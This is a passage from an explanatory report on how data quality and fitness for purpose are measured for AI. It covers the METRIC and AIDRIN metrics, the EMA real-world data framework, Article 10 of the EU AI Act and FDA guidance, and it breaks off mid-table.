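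Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, took a different approach in *Data Readiness Levels* (2017). Lawrence wanted a common language for the state of a dataset, because projects often overrun when nobody has allowed enough time to prepare the data. The paper proposes three bands, modelled on the scale that engineers use for the maturity of a technology:

- **Band C** concerns access. At the bottom are data that someone has merely heard about. At the top are data that a team can legally use and load into its software.
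- **Band B** concerns whether the data faithfully record what they are supposed to record. The team looks at errors, units, missing values and how people collected the data.
- **Band A** concerns whether the data suit a given task. The team may have to add labels, combine the data with another source or collect more.

Band B comes close to intrinsic quality, and Band A to task fitness. A team must state the task before it can place a dataset in Band A, so dataset B could reach Band A for the children's hospital but not for the adult ward. The European Medicines Agency also separates question-specific determinants of quality from foundational and intrinsic ones.

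Lawrence offered the bands as a rough outline and did not test them. They suit a team that already holds some data and wants to know how much work remains. But an adult ward that followed the bands strictly in order would spend weeks correcting dataset B's labels before checking whether it contained any data on adult hearts.

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposes that every dataset come with a document like the ones that accompany electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. In a section on uses, they list the tasks the dataset has already been used for, other tasks it might suit, and any tasks it should not be used for. They also describe anything about its contents or collection that could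 affect future uses.

The creators of dataset B might answer that the recordings suit research on children's hearts and that nobody should use them to diagnose adults. But creators can warn only about uses they have thought of, and they don't know each buyer's patients or machines. A datasheet also contains no scores or pass marks unless its writers add them. It gives buyers some of the facts they need to judge fitness, but they still have to make that judgement themselves.

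### Where completeness belongs

Matoni and colleagues highlight that frameworks classify completeness differently. Wang and Strong classify it as contextual, ISO classifies it as inherent, and a survey of quality in linked data (data that connect records across the web) treats it as intrinsic.

*A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports that Gong and colleagues (2023) condensed 20 papers into eight data quality dimensions, including completeness, timeliness and unbiasedness, and that the METRIC framework groups its dimensions into five clusters. Zhou and colleagues adopt Wang and Strong's four categories but count missing values under the intrinsic one. They also list a separate metric, comprehensiveness, which measures whether a dataset contains representative samples of everything in the population.

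| Framework | Where completeness goes | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Strong | Contextual | Enough breadth, depth and scope for the task |
| ISO/IEC 25012 | Inherent | Values for all expected attributes and related entities |
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Inherent | Mostly the share of values, records or labels present; the match with the population comes under representativeness |
| Data readiness levels | Bands B and A | Missing values in Band B; enough data for the question in Band A |
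| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Questions on contents and on uses | Missing information and sampling under contents; suitable tasks under uses |
| *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* | Missing values are intrinsic | Few missing values; coverage of the population is a separate metric |

Much of the disagreement comes from using "complete" in two senses. It can mean that the required fields are filled in the records a file contains, or that the data include everything the task requires, in which case records that nobody ever collected also count as missing.

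The arithmetic makes the difference plain. Jung and colleagues write most of the ISO metrics as

*X* = *A*/*B*,

where *B* is the number of elements to which a requirement applies and *A* is the number that meet it. To ask whether the fields are filled, let *B* be the number of cells in the file, which a computer can count. To ask whether everything needed is present, *B* must be a number that comes from the task. If a children's hospital needs examples of 25 conditions and a dataset covers 20 of them, the score is 20/25 = 80%, even if the file has no empty cells.

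The choice of *B* matters even when the question is only whether fields are filled. In a table of hospital data that researchers often use to test cleaning software, Jung and colleagues found that 98.7% of the cells had a value but only 83.3% of the rows were complete. A program that drops every incomplete row would lose a sixth of this table.

ISO's "inherent" completeness includes some of both intrinsic quality and task fitness. Its definition refers to "expected" attributes and entities, and somebody has to decide what to expect. Jung and colleagues list nine distinct completeness metrics across ISO/IEC 5259-2 and ISO/IEC 25024, the companion standard that supplies metrics for ISO/IEC 25012. Six require only the data. One requires reference data because it compares how often each value occurs with how often it should occur, and the other two require an expert's judgement.

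A dataset can improve on one kind of completeness while getting worse on the other. Suppose each of dataset B's 4,000 recordings has four fields (trace, age, sex and diagnosis) and 200 recordings lack an age. Then 98.75% of the cells (15,800 of 16,000) have a value, and 95% of the rows have no gaps. Suppose also that those 200 recordings are the only ones from newborns, because the clinic's form had no way to enter an age in days. Deleting incomplete records, one of the two remedies in Google's course, raises both figures to 100% but leaves the children's hospital with no recordings of newborns to train on.

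## What can be measured on the dataset alone?

Measuring a quality dimension such as accuracy requires a *metric*, a rule that turns the dimension into a number. The METRIC framework for medical AI now comes with a library of such rules. When researchers applied them to real heart recordings, they could easily compute counts and proportions. Measuring whether the recorded values and labels were correct was much harder, although wrong labels are the standard example of an intrinsic fault.

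### From 461 terms to 60 metrics

The framework began as a literature review. Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, identified 5,408 studies and kept 120. These used 461 different terms for aspects of data quality, often with conflicting definitions or none. The reviewers merged the terms into 15 dimensions in five clusters:

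| Cluster | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Measurement process | Two radiologists outline the same organ differently |
| Timeliness | A team uses 20-year-old cholesterol data to predict patients' current risk |
| Representativeness | A product is for all ages, but the data include nobody under 30 |
| Informativeness | The same record occurs more than once |
| Consistency | A five-year-old patient is 180 cm tall |

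Schwabe and colleagues left documentation, security and privacy out of their framework because a model learns only from a dataset's content. They also stressed that they had not designed the framework to judge a dataset "in vacuum". The review named no measures, so an assessor should choose one for each dimension and then decide whether the result is good enough for the intended use.

Becker and colleagues, a larger group that includes all five reviewers, supplied the measures in 2026. They first rearranged the framework into 26 dimensions, mostly by promoting former subdimensions, and also added one called task relevance. They consider 14 of the 26 mostly quantitative, and a focus group of 20 researchers collected 60 metrics for these. Other dimensions, such as the credibility of a source, still need human judgement.

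Each metric has a *metric card*, a short summary of its formula, its possible values, the data it needs and the ways it can mislead. One card covers the Bland-Altman coefficient of repeatability, which is

CoR = 1.96 × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the differences between two measurements of the same patient. If σ is 2 beats per minute for a heart rate monitor, the coefficient is 3.9, so about 95% of repeat readings should fall within four beats of each other. The card explains that lower is better and that every measurement needs a partner. It also warns that the coefficient doesn't detect a monitor that always reads too high.

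### The decision tree for accuracy

Becker and colleagues advise against computing all 60 metrics, since many need information that a given dataset lacks. They drew a decision tree for each of the 14 dimensions to help users choose metrics. For accuracy, the choice depends on whether a ground truth exists, and they count both trusted reference values and repeated measurements as ground truth.

1. If there is a ground truth, the user compares the data with it, for instance with the Bland-Altman coefficient.
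2. If there is none, the user checks for a blank measurement, such as a blood test run on a sample without the substance in question. The average blank reading plus three standard deviations gives the *limit of detection*, the smallest amount that the test can distinguish from nothing.
3. If there is no blank either, the tree ends at *entropy*, a measure of unpredictability.

PTB-XL, a collection of heart recordings, has neither a ground truth nor a blank, so Becker and colleagues had to use entropy. They expect that medical datasets will commonly lack both.

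The card defines entropy as

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log *p*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an error of size *x*. Without a ground truth, though, nobody has any errors to put into the formula. For the heart recordings, Becker and colleagues therefore used a variant called sample entropy, which measures how irregular the trace itself is. Electrical interference makes a trace more irregular and raises the score, but so can an irregular heartbeat that the machine recorded perfectly. A machine that recorded every voltage at half its true size would not raise the score at all.

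The average entropy for PTB-XL was 0.10, which Becker and colleagues say may suggest relatively clean data. They concede that entropy is not a classical measure of accuracy but defend it as a practical substitute. Entropy could help identify recordings to recheck, but it is weak evidence that the recorded voltages are correct.

### The test on PTB-XL

The decision trees led to 16 metrics. Becker and colleagues computed them for the whole collection and for three subsets that they had deliberately unbalanced. One subset had 4,000 men and 1,000 women, another had recordings from only one model of machine, and the last had 250 normal recordings and 4,750 with other diagnoses. These are some of the results:

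| Metric | Full collection | Mostly men | One machine | Few normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 21,837 | 5,000 | 4,048 | 5,000 |
| Hill number for sex | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Hill number for machine | 5.59 | 5.13 | 1.00 | 5.04 |
| Class imbalance ratio | 3.59 | 3.24 | 4.41 | 8.77 |
| Average entropy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Average recorded age | 62.77 | 60.84 | 70.88 | 69.71 |
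| Discrepancy between the sexes | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The *Hill number*, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species, gives the effective number of types in a dataset. If *p*ᵢ is the share of records that belong to type *i*, it is

*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1−*q*)).

The user chooses *q*, and higher values give more weight to common types. With *q* = 2, the formula becomes 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. For an even split between men and women,

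*D* = 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2.

For the subset with 80% men and 20% women,

*D* = 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 1/0.68 = 1.47.

This matches the published figure. With *q* = 1 the same subset would score 1.65, so two Hill numbers are comparable only if they use the same *q*. The formula also gives 1.47 for 80% women and 20% men, so a reader who sees only the number can't tell which sex is in the minority.

The Hill number for machines was 5.59, about as much variety as five or six equally common models, and fell to 1 when only one model was left. The class imbalance ratio, which is the size of the largest diagnostic class divided by the size of the smallest, rose from 3.59 to 8.77 in the subset with few normal recordings. This ratio does not reflect the sizes of the other classes.

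Becker and colleagues say these changes confirm that their approach is sensitive to meaningful variation in the data. But the Hill number depends only on the shares, so it had to fall when they made the shares less equal. The test is a useful check that the software follows the formulas, but it doesn't show that a fall from 2.00 to 1.47 would harm a model.

They also say that metrics unrelated to the disturbed properties stayed largely unchanged, but their results only partly support this. The last row of the table gives the maximum mean discrepancy between men and women, which is zero when two groups have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. It nearly doubled in the subset with few normal recordings, a bigger change than in the subset where the sex ratio itself was disturbed. In the same subset, the correlation between age and diagnosis fell from 0.17 to 0.08.

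### Readings that mislead

The recorded ages in PTB-XL span 298 years, from 2 to 300, because the dataset lists every age above 99 as 300 to protect the privacy of very old patients. Without those patients, the range is at most 97 years. The placeholder value also distorts the mean and standard deviation.

A completeness check doesn't catch a patient age of 300, because the cell is not empty. In their survey of metrics, *Data Readiness for AI*, Hiniduma, Byna and Bez (2024) describe a similar problem with "disguised" missing values, such as a zero that stands for "unknown". A person who knows how long people live will notice the age of 300, but a zero for the number of earlier heart attacks looks plausible.

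The completeness figures also require careful interpretation. The heart traces were 100% complete, but only 37% of the cells in the accompanying table had a value. Becker and colleagues caution that this need not indicate poor quality, because the table has a long and varied list of 26 columns. A column for notes about a pacemaker, for example, would be empty for most patients because most don't have one.

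For label noise, Becker and colleagues could report no number at all. Their decision tree starts from how many people labelled the data, because all its metrics compare one person's labels with another's. For two people it recommends *Cohen's kappa*,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is how often they agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two cardiologists each call 80 of 100 traces normal and agree on 90 traces. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.69. PTB-XL has at most two sets of labels per recording, and often only one, which ruled this out.

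A second cardiologist would not have shown for certain whether the labels were correct either, because two cardiologists who make the same mistakes agree perfectly and get a kappa of 1. A real buyer of dataset B would probably have only one set of labels and be unable to tell from the file that 6% of them are wrong.

### Where the task comes in

Becker and colleagues recommend starting from the intended use and its risks, and picking the dimensions that matter most for them. The task can then enter again through a metric's settings. Their measure of how current the data are is

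*Q* = exp(−*r* × age),

where *r* is the rate at which such data go out of date. With *r* set to 10⁻⁹, PTB-XL scored 0.36. If the age is in seconds, that corresponds to recordings about 32 years old. Halving *r* would raise the score to 0.60, and doubling it would lower the score to 0.13. Nothing in the recordings determines the right value of *r*. It depends on how quickly old recordings become misleading for the purpose at hand.

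Once people agree on the data, metric, settings and date, the task no longer affects the calculation, but they may still disagree about whether the result is good. According to the card, the Hill number favours even splits, "which might not always be desirable". A clinic where 80% of heart patients are men might prefer the subset that scored 1.47.

Schwabe and colleagues class representativeness, timeliness, device error, the importance of features and even noise as dependent on how the data will be used. A model trained on clean traces may do badly in a clinic whose machines are noisier than those that produced the training data, so they advise comparing the two noise levels.

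For the variety of patients, Becker and colleagues likewise say that the target population should be the reference. But the variety metrics they tried (the range, the average and standard deviation, and the Hill numbers) don't use one. They measure how varied the patients in PTB-XL are, not whether those patients resemble the ones in any particular hospital.

### AIDRIN, a general-purpose tool

*AI Data Readiness Inspector (AIDRIN) for Quantitative Assessment of Data Readiness* (Hiniduma, Byna and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that is not specific to medicine. A user uploads a table and selects metrics, and the program returns scores and charts. AIDRIN's documentation now lists six groups of metrics, covering data quality, structure, fairness, privacy risk, documentation and the relation between each feature and the answer to be predicted.

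AIDRIN gives users more freedom than Metric Hub's decision trees, which makes it easier to compute a number with little bearing on the task. In a trial on 1,000 German credit records, Hiniduma and colleagues found no duplicates. Two columns were only about 80% and 60% complete, and more than 75% of the records were for men. They also reported severe class imbalance, with the purpose of the loan as the class. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default would choose a different column and get a different result.

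Some of AIDRIN's metrics depend on more than the records. To estimate feature importance, the program trains a model on a target that the user names. Its score for the FAIR principles (which ask that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) is the percentage of expected entries present in the dataset's description. Scrambling every label in the file would not change that score. Schwabe and colleagues left the FAIR principles out of METRIC because, they argued, fitness for a purpose becomes a question only after someone has obtained the data.

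In one case, AIDRIN's measurements pointed to a data problem that seems to have reduced a model's accuracy. *AIDRIN 2.0* (Hiniduma, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) examined heart disease data from four hospitals before training a shared model. At one hospital, every patient belonged to the same class and one feature was always zero, possibly because missing values had been recorded as zeros. Leaving out that hospital raised the model's accuracy from 70.6% to 74.7%. This is a single comparison, and it doesn't show that the model would work for that hospital's own patients.

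Hiniduma and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that AIDRIN handled only tables. *Automated Data Readiness for Scientific AI* (2026) presents a rival tool, REDI, and argues that AIDRIN's metrics do not directly suit much scientific data, such as protein structures and climate grids. Metric Hub also covers images and time series, but users must still choose metrics that fit the type of data.

### From many numbers to one verdict

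Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) note that no accepted standard defines when a dataset is ready for AI. Their paper, *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data*, studies data from a nuclear physics experiment. Becker and colleagues expect thresholds to differ between uses, but they hope for general ranges and for evidence of tipping points beyond which a system gets worse. They think that until then, most of the metrics will be useful mainly for comparisons within one dataset.

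Finding a tipping point means changing one property at a time and retraining the model, but the properties of real data are hard to separate. Becker and colleagues built the one-machine subset from the machine with the highest average entropy, and entropy rose from 0.10 to 0.13. But the patients in that subset also had a higher average recorded age, and their diagnoses were less balanced. Becker and colleagues note that the extra entropy might therefore come from the patients rather than the machine. If a model trained on this subset did badly, its developers would also struggle to tell which of these differences was responsible.

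Even if every metric had a threshold, someone would have to combine the results. Becker and colleagues suggest a weighted average, a traffic-light system with a minimum for each metric, or a grade like the Nutri-Score on European food packaging. In 2024, Hiniduma and colleagues were planning a single "AIDRIN Score" but had not yet defined it.

Averaging quality scores can rank datasets differently depending on the weights and scales chosen, and the data don't determine either choice. If a children's hospital gives equal weight to the share of correct labels and the share of recordings from children, dataset A scores (99% + 10%)/2 = 54.5% and dataset B scores (94% + 100%)/2 = 97%. A overtakes B only if labels get more than about 95% of the weight. But if the hospital rescales the label score so that 90% correct becomes 0% and 100% correct stays at 100%, A overtakes B once labels get more than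 64% of the weight.

An average can also hide a gap that makes a dataset unfit for the task. If an adult ward counts the share of adults instead, B scores (94% + 0%)/2 = 47%, despite having no adults. A traffic-light system would reject B if the ward had set a minimum share of adults.

Another option is to publish the separate measurements and let each user weigh them. *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* (2026) takes this approach, on the grounds that readiness depends on the use case and that users can judge fitness for themselves when the data's properties are disclosed. The adult ward would then see the zero for adults itself, rather than an average that includes it.

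## How do regulators decide whether data suit a purpose?

Regulators have to go beyond publishing measurements and decide whether to approve an application. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, gives the most detailed account of how to get from measurements to a decision. Its *Data Quality Framework for EU medicines regulation* (2026) deals with *real-world data*, the records that hospitals, pharmacies and insurers make during ordinary care. Researchers use these records to study, for example, how patients fare on a medicine outside a clinical trial.

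The document, published on 27 March 2026, is a chapter of a broader framework that covers medical evidence generally, not only AI. *Data Quality Assessment for EU Regulatory Decision-Making*, by Caplan, Sabidó and colleagues, notes that the framework extends to laboratory, animal health and manufacturing data. The chapter leaves AI for possible future guidance but warns that predictive models may lose accuracy when patterns in the data change.

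### Three determinants of quality

EMA divides everything that bears on data quality into three kinds of *determinant*:

- **Foundational determinants** affect the quality of the data but are not directly part of the dataset, and they do not depend on a research question. They are the systems and processes behind the data, such as how staff enter diagnoses and how software converts the records.
- **Intrinsic determinants** are aspects of quality that someone can observe from the dataset alone, without knowing how anyone captured the data or what they are for. EMA treats metrics as belonging here.
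- **Question-specific determinants** are aspects that nobody can assess independently of a research question.

For dataset B, the 4,000 heart recordings from children, the number of duplicates is intrinsic, whether there are enough newborns for a given study is question-specific, and whether a second cardiologist checked each diagnosis is foundational. Two datasets could score the same on every metric even if only one came from a clinic that checked its diagnoses, so EMA wants data holders to document their procedures as well as their scores.

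The framework also has five quality dimensions. A metric can reveal something about four of them:

| Dimension | What metrics can show | What the research question decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Some errors, such as a discharge date before the admission date | How many errors are acceptable |
| Extensiveness | How many patients and values are present | Whether that is enough |
| Coherence | Whether formats and codes match | Whether they match well enough |
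| Timeliness | The delay before release, if the data carry dates | How long a delay is acceptable |
| Relevance | Nothing | Whether the data contain the right kind of information |

Relevance here means only that a database contains the right kind of information. A database without genetic information is irrelevant to a study of how common a mutation is, however large and accurate it may be. A database that has genetic information but too few patients is relevant but not extensive enough.

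EMA's list of metrics goes beyond its own definition of "intrinsic", because some of them require information from outside the file. A program can count empty cells using the file alone, but rejecting a blood pressure of 1000/500 requires some knowledge of the human body. Other metrics compare the file with national statistics. *Coverage* is the share of a target population that appears in the database, so someone must specify that population before coverage can be calculated. In practice, the metrics are those a data holder can calculate before a researcher poses a question.

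### The rule on thresholds

Under EMA's main rule, people can measure data quality without a research question, but "no thresholds or acceptance criteria can be established independently from it". The chapter therefore sets no pass marks.

The reason is that the same error rate can be harmless for one question and ruinous for another. Suppose a hospital uses dataset B to estimate how common a finding is, and any label has a 6% chance of being wrong. If 30% of the children truly have an abnormal trace, the labels will show about

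0.30 × 0.94 + 0.70 × 0.06 = 32.4%,

which is close enough for planning staff numbers. If only 1% of them have a certain rare condition, the labels will show about

0.01 × 0.94 + 0.99 × 0.06 = 6.9%,

nearly seven times the true figure. No limit on wrong labels could be right for both questions.

Thresholds also depend on the circumstances of a study. Researchers studying a rare disease may have to accept a poor source because there is no better one. In a pandemic, doctors record cases in a hurry while the definition of a case keeps changing. A statistical correction for measurement error can also make a higher error rate tolerable.

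EMA says in a footnote that a threshold based on the general questions a dataset is expected to serve would be largely a matter of discretion unless someone clearly defines the intended uses. It adds that a dataset below such a threshold could still be valuable where data are scarce. The rule does allow thresholds for a class of similar questions. If the rule is right, the thresholds that the METRIC researchers still lack will have to be set separately for each class.

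The chapter's introduction to the reliability metrics calls for reference thresholds "where applicable" to standardise assessments across different applications. This seems inconsistent with the chapter's rule unless those thresholds are only starting points.

The other half of the rule, that data quality can be measured without a research question, also has a limit. EMA advises researchers to calculate metrics for the patients they intend to study, because the results can change when they select a subset. In the earlier example, 95% of the recordings in dataset B had an age, but none of the newborns' recordings did. Only someone planning to study newborns would think to check them separately.

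### From documentation to detailed assessment

The assessment starts with a research question and a minimum list of the data it requires. It then has two steps.

In step 1, researchers check whether the data are relevant, which they can do from documentation before they have access to any records. They look at how and why the holder collected the data and which variables the data dictionary lists. They can also consult a public catalogue of data sources that EMA runs with the national medicines agencies. Researchers who need genetic information can then rule out a database without it before spending weeks measuring its error rates.

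In step 2, researchers assess in detail the records the study would use. They specify the patients, treatment, comparison group, outcomes and length of follow-up, and translate each into variables. They rate how critical each item is and set their minimum requirements before they look at the results. Otherwise they could adjust the requirements to fit the data.

EMA generally wants researchers to choose data to match the question, but it lets them adjust the question in some cases. When a database captures a rare disease poorly but a broader group of diseases well, a study may examine the broader group if it is also of interest. If a study of cause and effect lacks data on an important confounder (a factor that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare), the researchers may need another source.

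### The leukaemia example

EMA illustrates Step 2 with an imaginary study of chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a blood cancer, based on health records from several sites. The study compares patients who took a BTK inhibitor, a type of cancer drug, with patients who received only supportive care. These are some of the entries:

| Item | Importance | Requirement | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who meet the entry criteria | Medium | 5,000 | 6,000 |
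| Patients on a BTK inhibitor | High | 300 | 315 |
| Comparison patients | Medium | 300 | 270 |
| Delay before data are available | Medium | At most 2 years | 3 years on average |
| Explicit record of no cancer treatment | High | No figure | 20% of patients |
| Date of death | High | No figure | 20% of patients known to have died |
| Status of a genetic change, the 17p deletion | Low | No figure | 70% of patients |

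The comparison depends on the sizes of the smaller groups, not just on the total of 6,000 patients. The comparison group has 270 patients instead of the required 300, so it is 10% too small. For a simple average, uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so this shortfall makes the group's result only about 5% less precise. The three-year delay exceeds its limit by a larger percentage, and it leaves out the most recent patients.

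The missing dates of death look more serious than either shortfall, because overall survival is one of the study's key outcomes and calculating how long a patient survived requires the date of death. Yet the link between the records and the death registry passed its statistical checks for 100% of patients, so a reader who saw only that reliability score would think the survival data were excellent.

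The comparison group has another weakness. Only 20% of patients have an explicit note that they received no cancer treatment. For the rest, researchers would have to assume that no record of treatment means no treatment. EMA notes that this assumption is safer for major events, such as a heart attack, than for routine tests, which may be ordered but never done.

EMA gives no overall verdict on the example, but it recommends a structured method for cases where metrics conflict, such as weighting the scores or giving priority to the critical items. Weighted scores can hide a gap that makes the data unsuitable, as in the adult ward example, where averaging hid the lack of adults. If critical items took priority, the dates of death would rule the data out for a survival study. The researchers might still be able to do a narrower study, because 85% of patients have at least one assessment of whether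 their cancer responded to treatment.

The same records would probably pass for a different question. Suppose researchers want to know how old patients were when they started a BTK inhibitor before 2020. They don't need a comparison group or dates of death, and a three-year delay doesn't matter. Every patient has a date of birth or an age at registration, and 90% have a start date for treatment. Half of the start dates give only the month, but that is precise enough to calculate an age in years.

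If the researchers instead ask about a drug that came onto the market last year, the three-year delay rules the records out. If they ask whether the drugs work better in patients with the 17p deletion, the 30% of patients with unknown status become a serious problem. EMA could rate that item as low in importance only because researchers in its hypothetical study could fill the gap with published estimates.

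Doing all this for a real submission takes software and checklists. Caplan and colleagues compared four other frameworks and seven tools with the EMA framework and found that none covered everything. The tools most often dealt with completeness, precision, plausibility and format. They seldom dealt with accuracy, relevance or coverage, which are hard to assess from a file alone, but they also neglected duplicates, which are easy to find. Caplan and colleagues conclude that regulators should not require any one tool. They work for drug companies, which would have to use any required tool, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the gaps they found support it.

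### Article 10 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act legally requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as programs for screening job applicants, to use suitable data. The requirement is in Article 10. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a talk by James Davenport, quotes the article. Davenport leads the European working group that is writing a technical standard for it.

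The article applies to training data, to test data and to the *validation data* that developers use for choosing between versions of a model. If a system involves no training, only the test data have to comply. Suppose a company trains a high-risk program on dataset B and plans to sell it to children's hospitals. The main phrases of the third paragraph would bear on it as follows:

- **"Relevant"** is the only requirement without a qualifier. Children's heart traces clearly bear on the program's purpose, while the company would have to explain why it had included recordings of adults.
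- **"Sufficiently representative"** needs a population to compare with. The next sentence of the article points to the people on whom the system will be used, so the company must compare dataset B with the children its customers treat. The law gives no figure for "sufficiently".
- **"Free of errors"** comes closest to intrinsic quality. Taken literally, it would rule out almost every real dataset, but the words "to the best extent possible" come before it. A 6% error rate therefore does not automatically break the law. A company that could easily have corrected the labels and did not bother would be in a weaker position.
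- **"Complete"** comes under the same softening words. The phrase that follows it favours the wider sense of the word, that the data include everything the task needs.
- **"In view of the intended purpose"** ties the test to a use, but the grammar does not settle how far back it reaches.

The last point affects what counts as an error. Suppose dataset B records the wrong sex for some patients, and the program never uses that field. If "in view of the intended purpose" applies only to "complete", these entries are errors like any others. If it applies to the whole list, the company can argue that they do not matter. But the company would need the correct sex to check whether the program works equally well for girls and boys, which weakens that argument.

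The fourth paragraph also requires datasets to take into account what is particular to the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of use, as far as the purpose requires. This is close to what earlier sections called the deployment context. If dataset B came from one country and the company sells to hospitals in another, the company has to consider differences in the patients, the machines and how doctors use those machines.

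Several datasets can meet the requirements together, so if the company added dataset A's recordings of children to dataset B, the combined data could meet them.

Article 10 also regulates how developers manage their data. Its second paragraph requires them to state their assumptions about what the data measure and represent, assess whether the data are sufficient and suitable, and look for gaps. They must also look for biases that could endanger health, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Most of the article is therefore a test of fitness, and it sets no metric or threshold.

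Looking for bias sometimes requires information that privacy law protects, such as a patient's ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, moved the permission to use such data from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Developers may use the protected data only if other data would not suffice, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. The permission now extends to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, though it does not oblige them to look for bias.

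### The new dates and the missing standard

The amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, left paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 10 unchanged but postponed the date from which developers must comply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the high-risk deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. An independent guide to the changes, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the delays at 16 and 12 months respectively.

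The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards as one reason for amending the Act. A *harmonised standard* turns the general terms of an EU law into specific requirements, and regulators presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. The planned standard for Article 10 is prEN 18284 ("pr" marks a draft). According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. ISO/IEC 5259-2 already includes similar characteristics.

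Work on the draft began in September 2024. In August 2026, Germany's standards body, DIN, still listed it as a project with a planned number. The same European committee had already produced CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), but that is a technical report, which gives information and sets no requirements.

Davenport's outline of the draft, as it stood in June 2025, treats raw data and annotations (labels that people add) in separate chapters. The separation makes sense for heart data, because a perfect trace can be labelled with the wrong diagnosis. Other chapters cover releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset, and keeping test data independent in meaning as well as in origin.

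By EMA's reasoning, a standard can specify how every developer should calculate representativeness, but it cannot set one pass mark for both heart traces and job applications. Davenport's working group similarly left the rule on sensitive data out of the standard, partly because members did not know how to standardise terms such as "strictly necessary". It is not obvious that "sufficiently representative" would be easier to standardise.

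### Relevant and reliable data in the United States

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding draft guidance on AI models whose results companies use as evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, recommends that the data behind such a model be "fit for use", meaning both relevant and reliable. FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still described the guidance as a draft in June 2026. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reports that CDER, the agency's drug centre, intends to issue further guidance on AI.

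FDA considers data *relevant* if they include the key variables and enough representative participants or, for a model used in a factory, if they represent the manufacturing process. It considers data *reliable* if they are accurate, complete and traceable. FDA's "relevant" is broader than EMA's because it also covers having enough of the right patients, which EMA assigns to extensiveness. FDA's "reliable" is closer to intrinsic quality, though "complete" is as ambiguous here as elsewhere.

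The FDA gives the example of Drug A, which occasionally causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who can go home. A description like this, of what the model does and how much depends on its output, is called the model's *context of use*.

The risk rating combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. Drug A's model is high-risk because it alone determines which patients go home, and a mistake could kill someone. FDA contrasts it with a camera system that checks the fill volume of another drug's vials. A wrong volume would also be serious, but staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the risk is medium. For high-risk models, FDA expects companies to provide more detail and meet stricter performance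 standards.

FDA's example stops at the risk rating, but the data test is easy to apply to it. Records from the earlier trials should be fairly reliable on who had the reaction, because every participant was under observation. If the new trial admits much older patients, those records are just as accurate and complete but less relevant. Records from ordinary care might include older patients but miss reactions that happened at home.

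The data used to test the model must also be fit for use and independent of the data used to develop it. For example, they could come from another trial or health system. The company must explain how the test data apply to the context of use.

If the evidence falls short, the company can add data, change the model, reduce the model's role by bringing in other evidence, or revise the context of use. For Drug A, a doctor might review each participant before discharge. The dataset would be the same, but less would depend on it, so it might be adequate for the new plan even though it was inadequate for the original one.

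In January 2026, FDA (2026) announced ten principles it had drawn up with EMA for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. The two agencies still define relevance differently in their own documents on data, so a company applying to both cannot simply copy its answer on relevance from one application to the other.

### Who makes each judgement

EMA divides the work between the *data holder*, such as a hospital or a patient registry, and the *data user*, such as a drug company. The holder records where the data came from, publishes metrics and describes the variables. The user decides whether the data are fit for the study. The regulator issues guidance and checks how the user validated and interpreted the data.

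This division follows from the rule on thresholds. A hospital that records heart traces for patient care does not know what questions researchers will ask ten years later, so it can measure the quality of its data but cannot declare them adequate for those questions. EMA does ask data holders to indicate what their data can be used for. This helps users choose a source, but users still have to decide whether the data suit their purpose.

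The European Health Data Space, an EU law of 2025 on access to health data, works in a similar way. It creates a *data quality and utility label*, which holders apply to their own datasets and which is compulsory if public money helped pay for the data. The label covers six matters:

- documentation, including the source of the data
- technical quality, such as completeness, accuracy and consistency
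- the holder's procedures for managing quality
- coverage of the population and period
- the time it takes to supply the data
- changes such as links to other datasets

While drafting its chapter, EMA consulted QUANTUM, a project working on the label. Despite the word "utility" in its name, the label describes a dataset for many possible users and does not certify it for any one study. A good label on dataset B would help a children's hospital find it, but an adult ward would see the same label, and neither could tell from the label alone whether the data suit its purpose.

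The AI Act and the FDA draft place more of the burden on the developer:

| Rule | Describes the data | Judges fitness | Checks the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
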